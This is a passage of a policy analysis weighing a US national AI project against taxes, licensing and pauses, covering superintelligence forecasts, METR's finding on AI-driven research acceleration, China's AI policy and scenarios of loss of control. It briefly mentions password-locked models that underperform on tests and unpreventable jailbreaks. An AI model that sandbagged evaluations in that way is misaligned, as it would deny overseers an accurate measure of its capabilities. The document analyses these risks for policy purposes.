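Sanders wants to slow AI down and share its profits, while supporters of a national project want to build it faster. Their plans would still have some of the same drawbacks.

| | Effect on speed | Who gains power over developers | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share tax | Probably slower | Seven commissioners | Shareholders |
| Ban and licensing | Much slower | A cabinet department | Developers and their customers |
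| White House accord | Little change | Auditors, with no legal powers | The companies |
| National project | Faster | The president and the project's head | Taxpayers and companies whose orders wait |

A licensing department would need many of the same scarce experts as a national project. Its inspectors would have to examine unreleased models, so more people could leak or steal them. The government would probably have to vet those inspectors and guard their offices. Researchers who disliked either arrangement could leave the country. Both arrangements would also give officials some influence over which companies survive.

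A pause would avoid two of a national project's largest drawbacks. It wouldn't need a 5-gigawatt training site or give China a reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough. But a later president could use the same legal powers for the opposite purpose. That president could charter only one lab, and if the public already held half of every company, the president's commissioners could vote for a merger.

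## Which assumptions would justify tight control

A national project would be expensive and hard to undo, so it is justified only if several assumptions are all true. The first is that superintelligence is near, since otherwise ordinary regulation would have time to work. The next two are that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that China is trying to build it too. The last is that the United States would keep its lead and use it to make the system safe, under a government that is both competent and restrained. Aschenbrenner argued for most of these assumptions in 2024. Evidence since then has strengthened some and weakened others.

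### How near is superintelligence?

The shortest prominent forecasts are for 2027. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Its members put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The blogger thezvi quotes these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* and is slightly more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

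Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. He thinks models still need to learn continuously from experience, remember more over long tasks and stop making basic logical errors. He has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously, so his public dates may be partly advocacy.

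Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Taken together, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That survey is now old, and forecasts of slow progress have done badly since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18.

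Forecasts also change quickly. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's group expected superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that by April Kokotajlo's estimate for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his estimate for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. These forecasts concern different milestones, but a government that planned a ten-year programme around any one forecast would have had to revise it within months.

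The group said the biggest reason for its November change was a report by METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Their main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

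METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, AI has begun to speed up AI research, which is how Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead to superintelligence. METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR itself pointed out many of the finding's weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said they were about 12 times as productive with the latest model, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Its researchers saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that they had little confidence in that conclusion.

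Outsiders can't check much of this. The November forecasts rest heavily on a single report about one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

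The best evidence against a very early date comes from how AI performs at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal research tasks. At OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates based on general test scores were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

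A fortyfold gap is only a little over five doublings. If task lengths doubled every four months, which is Kokotajlo's estimate for the standard tests, AI would close it in less than two years. Naam's more damaging claim is that performance on real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly than that between June and October. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident only that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, so other kinds of spending may have contributed.

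Any forecast based on task lengths also has a basic problem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that nobody knows what task length would correspond to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite length would.

Superintelligence before 2030 is therefore a serious possibility, and governments should plan for it. But the case for a national project depends on superintelligence arriving within a fairly narrow range of dates. If it arrives in 2027, the government won't have time to build secure sites, since the Energy Department's campus at Paducah won't be finished until 2031 or 2032. If it arrives in the 2040s, the government has time to try lighter measures first. The case for starting a project now is strongest if superintelligence arrives around the early 2030s.

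### Would the first country to build it dominate the others?

No experiment can show whether superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Barnett and Scher believe it would be powerful enough to threaten human survival, but they give three reasons it might not provide that advantage. A superintelligence might be unable to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Rivals might use sabotage or war to prevent anyone from building the weapons it designed. The actions needed to secure the world might be technologically impossible.

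Retaliation is the hardest of these to rule out. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If an American system could find and disable 99% of them in a surprise attack, about six would be left, and an American president would have to be willing to lose several cities. Nobody could rehearse such a strike, and it would have to be almost perfect to be useful.

Another school of thought holds that countries gain power from new technology mainly by using it widely. In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, change warfare broadly but slowly, and that the armies that benefit most can draw on a strong civilian industry. Electricity gave industrial countries better factories, communications and ships over several decades, but it didn't give the country that first generated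 it a winning weapon.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of a method from the products built on it and from how fast people adopt those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform economies too, and doubt that greater intelligence alone gives a system much power over the physical world.

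This view is most convincing for weapons that have to be manufactured. A superintelligence might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but the government would still need factories, test ranges and trained crews. The view is less convincing for hacking, because software can spread worldwide in minutes without new factories. A country with a large lead in hacking could do great damage before any slow process of adoption began. It is much more doubtful that such a country could also disable submarines at sea, because their crews can launch missiles without the internet.

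Superintelligence might also speed up adoption, by running factories or persuading officials to buy its designs. Narayanan and Kapoor think real-world testing and safety rules would still determine how quickly this happens. Those limits are weaker in wartime, when governments accept more risk, so the history of factories may be a poor guide to how quickly adoption would happen in a military emergency.

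If Ding and Dafoe are right, a secret project could weaken the United States by keeping the best models away from the businesses that would make the country stronger. Barnett and Scher raise a possible compromise, in which a project would pursue one specific strategic advantage with less capable systems instead of building superintelligence and hoping to find a use for it. For example, it could supply AI workers to American companies and turn the resulting economic lead into influence abroad. That would be slower, but the government would run less risk of losing control.

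### Is China racing to the same goal?

China's official plans put more emphasis on using AI than on building superintelligence. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, published in August 2025, set targets of more than 70% adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines are consistent with Ding and Dafoe's theory. Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate aim.

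Chinese spending also looks small for a race to superintelligence. Bank of America estimated that China would invest between $84 billion and $98 billion in AI in 2025, more than half of it from the government. Four American companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. The figures cover different years and include different things, and Chinese construction costs are lower, but a sevenfold gap is too large for these differences to fully explain.

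The best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models, the leading American model's advantage over the leading Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. But users may not notice the differences that matter most in research or hacking.

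These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. METR learned of three that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026, and the acceleration METR measured depends partly on them. The American lead may therefore be longer than it appears from public models. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and Americans know even less about those.

Some supporters of an American project would point to China's treatment of its own researchers. In March 2025 Chinese officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before any foreign trip. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* says that officials chose them for their importance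 to the country rather than their seniority.

In September the authorities extended the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both reports come from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources. Nobody knows how many people the rules cover. The government has been more open about separate rules that took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that these rules let officials stop anyone they consider a danger to industrial or technological security from leaving.

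The clearest case is Manus, whose AI agents do tasks such as market research and data analysis. Its Chinese founders closed their offices in China in July 2025 and moved the business to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators opened an investigation in January and summoned the two founders to Beijing in March, then barred them from leaving. On 27 April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

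The agency used a security review of foreign investment that dates from 2021. In The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk*, the consultant Han Shen Lin takes the order to mean that Chinese AI talent and technology "are not for sale to American companies". Moving to Singapore had given Manus little protection. In August the company announced it was becoming independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

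These measures show that Beijing considers AI researchers a strategic asset and wants to keep them, but not that it is racing to superintelligence. Manus builds its product on other companies' models and has never trained its own, so losing it would hardly have affected such a race. A government that only wanted to protect its industry from American buyers and recruiters would have done the same. The United States also restricts the export of AI technology, and it had no national project when it began.

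China has shown that a state can control researchers tightly without merging their companies. But Bloomberg's reporters warned that such control might force ambitious engineers to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. American vetting could have the same effect on foreign researchers, who can more easily go elsewhere.

Better evidence of a secret Chinese project would include rival labs pooling their chips, large data centres without customers, and leading scientists who stopped publishing. Barnett and Scher want the American government to track signs like these. Travel restrictions will make some of these signs harder to interpret, because a researcher who disappears from foreign conferences may have been refused permission to attend. On the public evidence, China is competing hard in AI, and at least one of its large companies wants superintelligence, but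 the state hasn't organised a race to build it. An American national project might lead the Chinese government to start one.

### Can the United States keep a lead and use it for safety?

Suppose China is seven months behind and progresses at the pace both countries managed in 2024. If American developers stopped to fix a safety problem, they would have seven months before China caught up. If China had meanwhile automated research and doubled its speed, the American developers would have only three and a half months. Faster research makes a lead more valuable militarily, since each month contains more progress, but it doesn't give the leader more time to be careful.

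Export controls could slow China down, but Barnett and Scher mention that shortages could also push Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods, and that controls could help create a chip industry outside American influence. Chinese chipmakers already hold 41% of their home market for AI chips, according to figures in The Decoder. Barnett and Scher also doubt that a project could measure its lead accurately. A developer can train a model to perform badly on tests unless the user supplies a password, and no known test can establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

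The government would also have to be willing to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier lab to do so. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The president would have authority over a national project, so Trump's disagreement counts against the assumption that a project would use its lead for safety. It isn't conclusive, because a later president might think differently, and the labs themselves hadn't slowed down. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration during the same months.

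A few months might also be too little time. Barnett and Scher think that researchers may need decades to learn how to shape the goals of very capable systems. Even if they are too pessimistic, a project would need a plan for using the time. They suggest preparing lists of safety experiments so that automated researchers could start on them at once. They also want developers to practise writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Early attempts might show that nobody can write a convincing one.

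One proposed warning sign, that developers can't prevent jailbreaks, has already appeared. Anthropic admitted in June that no developer can prevent them all. If developers can't do this, they will probably also fail to give a model more complicated safety properties. A cautious project would treat that as a reason to slow down, but a project in a race would have good excuses to carry on.

### Would the government be competent and restrained?

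The government's record with frontier AI is short and not encouraging. In 2026, officials announced one order against Anthropic before writing its legal justification, and they never explained the other. These were hurried decisions about a single company. A national project would require many more decisions, with less outside scrutiny.

The history of nuclear weapons provides better evidence for the other side. The United States never used its early monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation helped restrain governments after 1949, and supporters of a decisive advantage in AI hope to remove that fear.

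Barnett and Scher describe how government could fail in two opposite ways. Officials might use the AI system to seize power, or they might worry so much about abuse that they never used it, and the country would have taken the risks of building it for nothing. Preventing rival projects abroad might also require surveillance too intrusive for voters to accept.

Tight control would be easier to justify if the project's leaders openly acknowledged the danger of catastrophe and tested their safeguards with drills and simulated whistleblowing. Leaders would also need a reason to stop if the strategy proved too dangerous, even though stopping might mean giving up their own power. No government has shown that it can meet these conditions for AI.

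Leaving the companies alone has risks too. Barnett and Scher doubt Forethought's view that several private projects would spread power more evenly. They expect enormous economic inequality either way, and point out that one person could use advanced AI for blackmail even if other companies had similar systems. Distrust of government is a good reason not to give officials a monopoly, but executives wouldn't necessarily be safer.

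### Four scenarios and seven conditions

Barnett and Scher compare a national project with three alternatives. Under their preferred plan, called Off Switch and Halt, countries would build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them for as long as necessary. The other two are Light-Touch, which resembles the present, with private companies in charge, and Threat of Sabotage, which resembles MAIM.

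| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| **US National Project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project gets its one good rating because a single authority could impose safeguards and keep models away from terrorists. The halt gets better ratings partly because they seem to describe one that is already working. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve and isn't a complete strategy, since somebody would still have to decide when and how to resume. A fair comparison would also include the chance that negotiations fail or a country cheats.

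They identify seven ways in which a national project could fail. To succeed, it would have to do all of the following:

1. Stay ahead of China.
2. Keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and hostile states.
3. Avoid a war, including one that starts with sabotage.
4. Have enough chips, and methods good enough to reach superintelligence.
5. Build a system that does what its makers intend.
6. Turn that system into a decisive advantage.
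7. Govern it without a seizure of power or political paralysis.

A plan that depends on seven conditions can be unlikely to work even if each condition looks likely. Suppose the project has a 90% chance of meeting each one, and that the results are independent. Its chance of meeting all seven is 0.9^7, or about 48%. At 80% each, the chance falls to 21%, and at 95% it rises to 70%. To have a 90% chance overall, the project would need about a 98.5% chance of meeting each condition.

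The 90% is only an example. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and they probably aren't independent. Wise leaders would improve the project's chances on several conditions at once, raising the overall chance of success. But meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Better security keeps models from terrorists but may provoke an attack, and very fast research makes a decisive advantage more likely but leaves less time to make the system safe. With 90% for each condition, the overall chance could be anywhere from 30%, if the failures never overlapped, to 90%, if they always happened together.

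The failures also differ in how much harm they do. If the project couldn't reach superintelligence because its methods stopped improving, the country would lose money but keep a lot of useful chips. If it built a superintelligence it couldn't control, everyone might die. So with a 48% chance of success, only part of the remaining 52% is a chance of disaster. A halt also depends on a chain of conditions, including agreement between rivals and reliable inspections, but a failed attempt at an agreement would usually leave countries free to try something else.

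### Which measures need which assumptions

Much of the disagreement about tight control comes from treating it as a single package. Guarding model weights makes sense as long as somebody wants to steal them, even if China isn't racing and superintelligence is decades away, because criminals could misuse models that already exist. The most extreme security measures, which would force a developer to stop selling its best model, require much stronger assumptions.

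Strict vetting of ordinary researchers is harder to justify. Because it would exclude many talented people, it makes sense only if the benefits come soon and the secrets it protects are worth more than the lost work. Expanding the electricity supply requires the fewest assumptions about superintelligence, since companies would use the power for ordinary AI services, although officials would have to distribute it fairly.

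A central project is justified only if every assumption holds. The assumptions needed to justify public ownership depend on its purpose. Sanders wants the public to share the profits, which would make sense even if superintelligence never arrived, but only if the officials voting the shares could be trusted. Government ownership aimed at beating China would require all the assumptions behind a central project, because ownership alone wouldn't speed up research.

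| Measure | Superintelligence is near | First builder dominates | China is racing to it | Lead can be kept and spent on safety | Government is competent and restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded weights | Only for the strictest security | No | No, theft is enough | No | Competent at security |
| Staff vetting | Yes | Partly | Partly, rivals must be able to use the ideas | Yes, secrecy must protect a useful lead | Yes |
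| Power supply | No | No | No | No | Fair in sharing out power |
| Central project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public ownership, to share profits | No | No | No | No | Yes |
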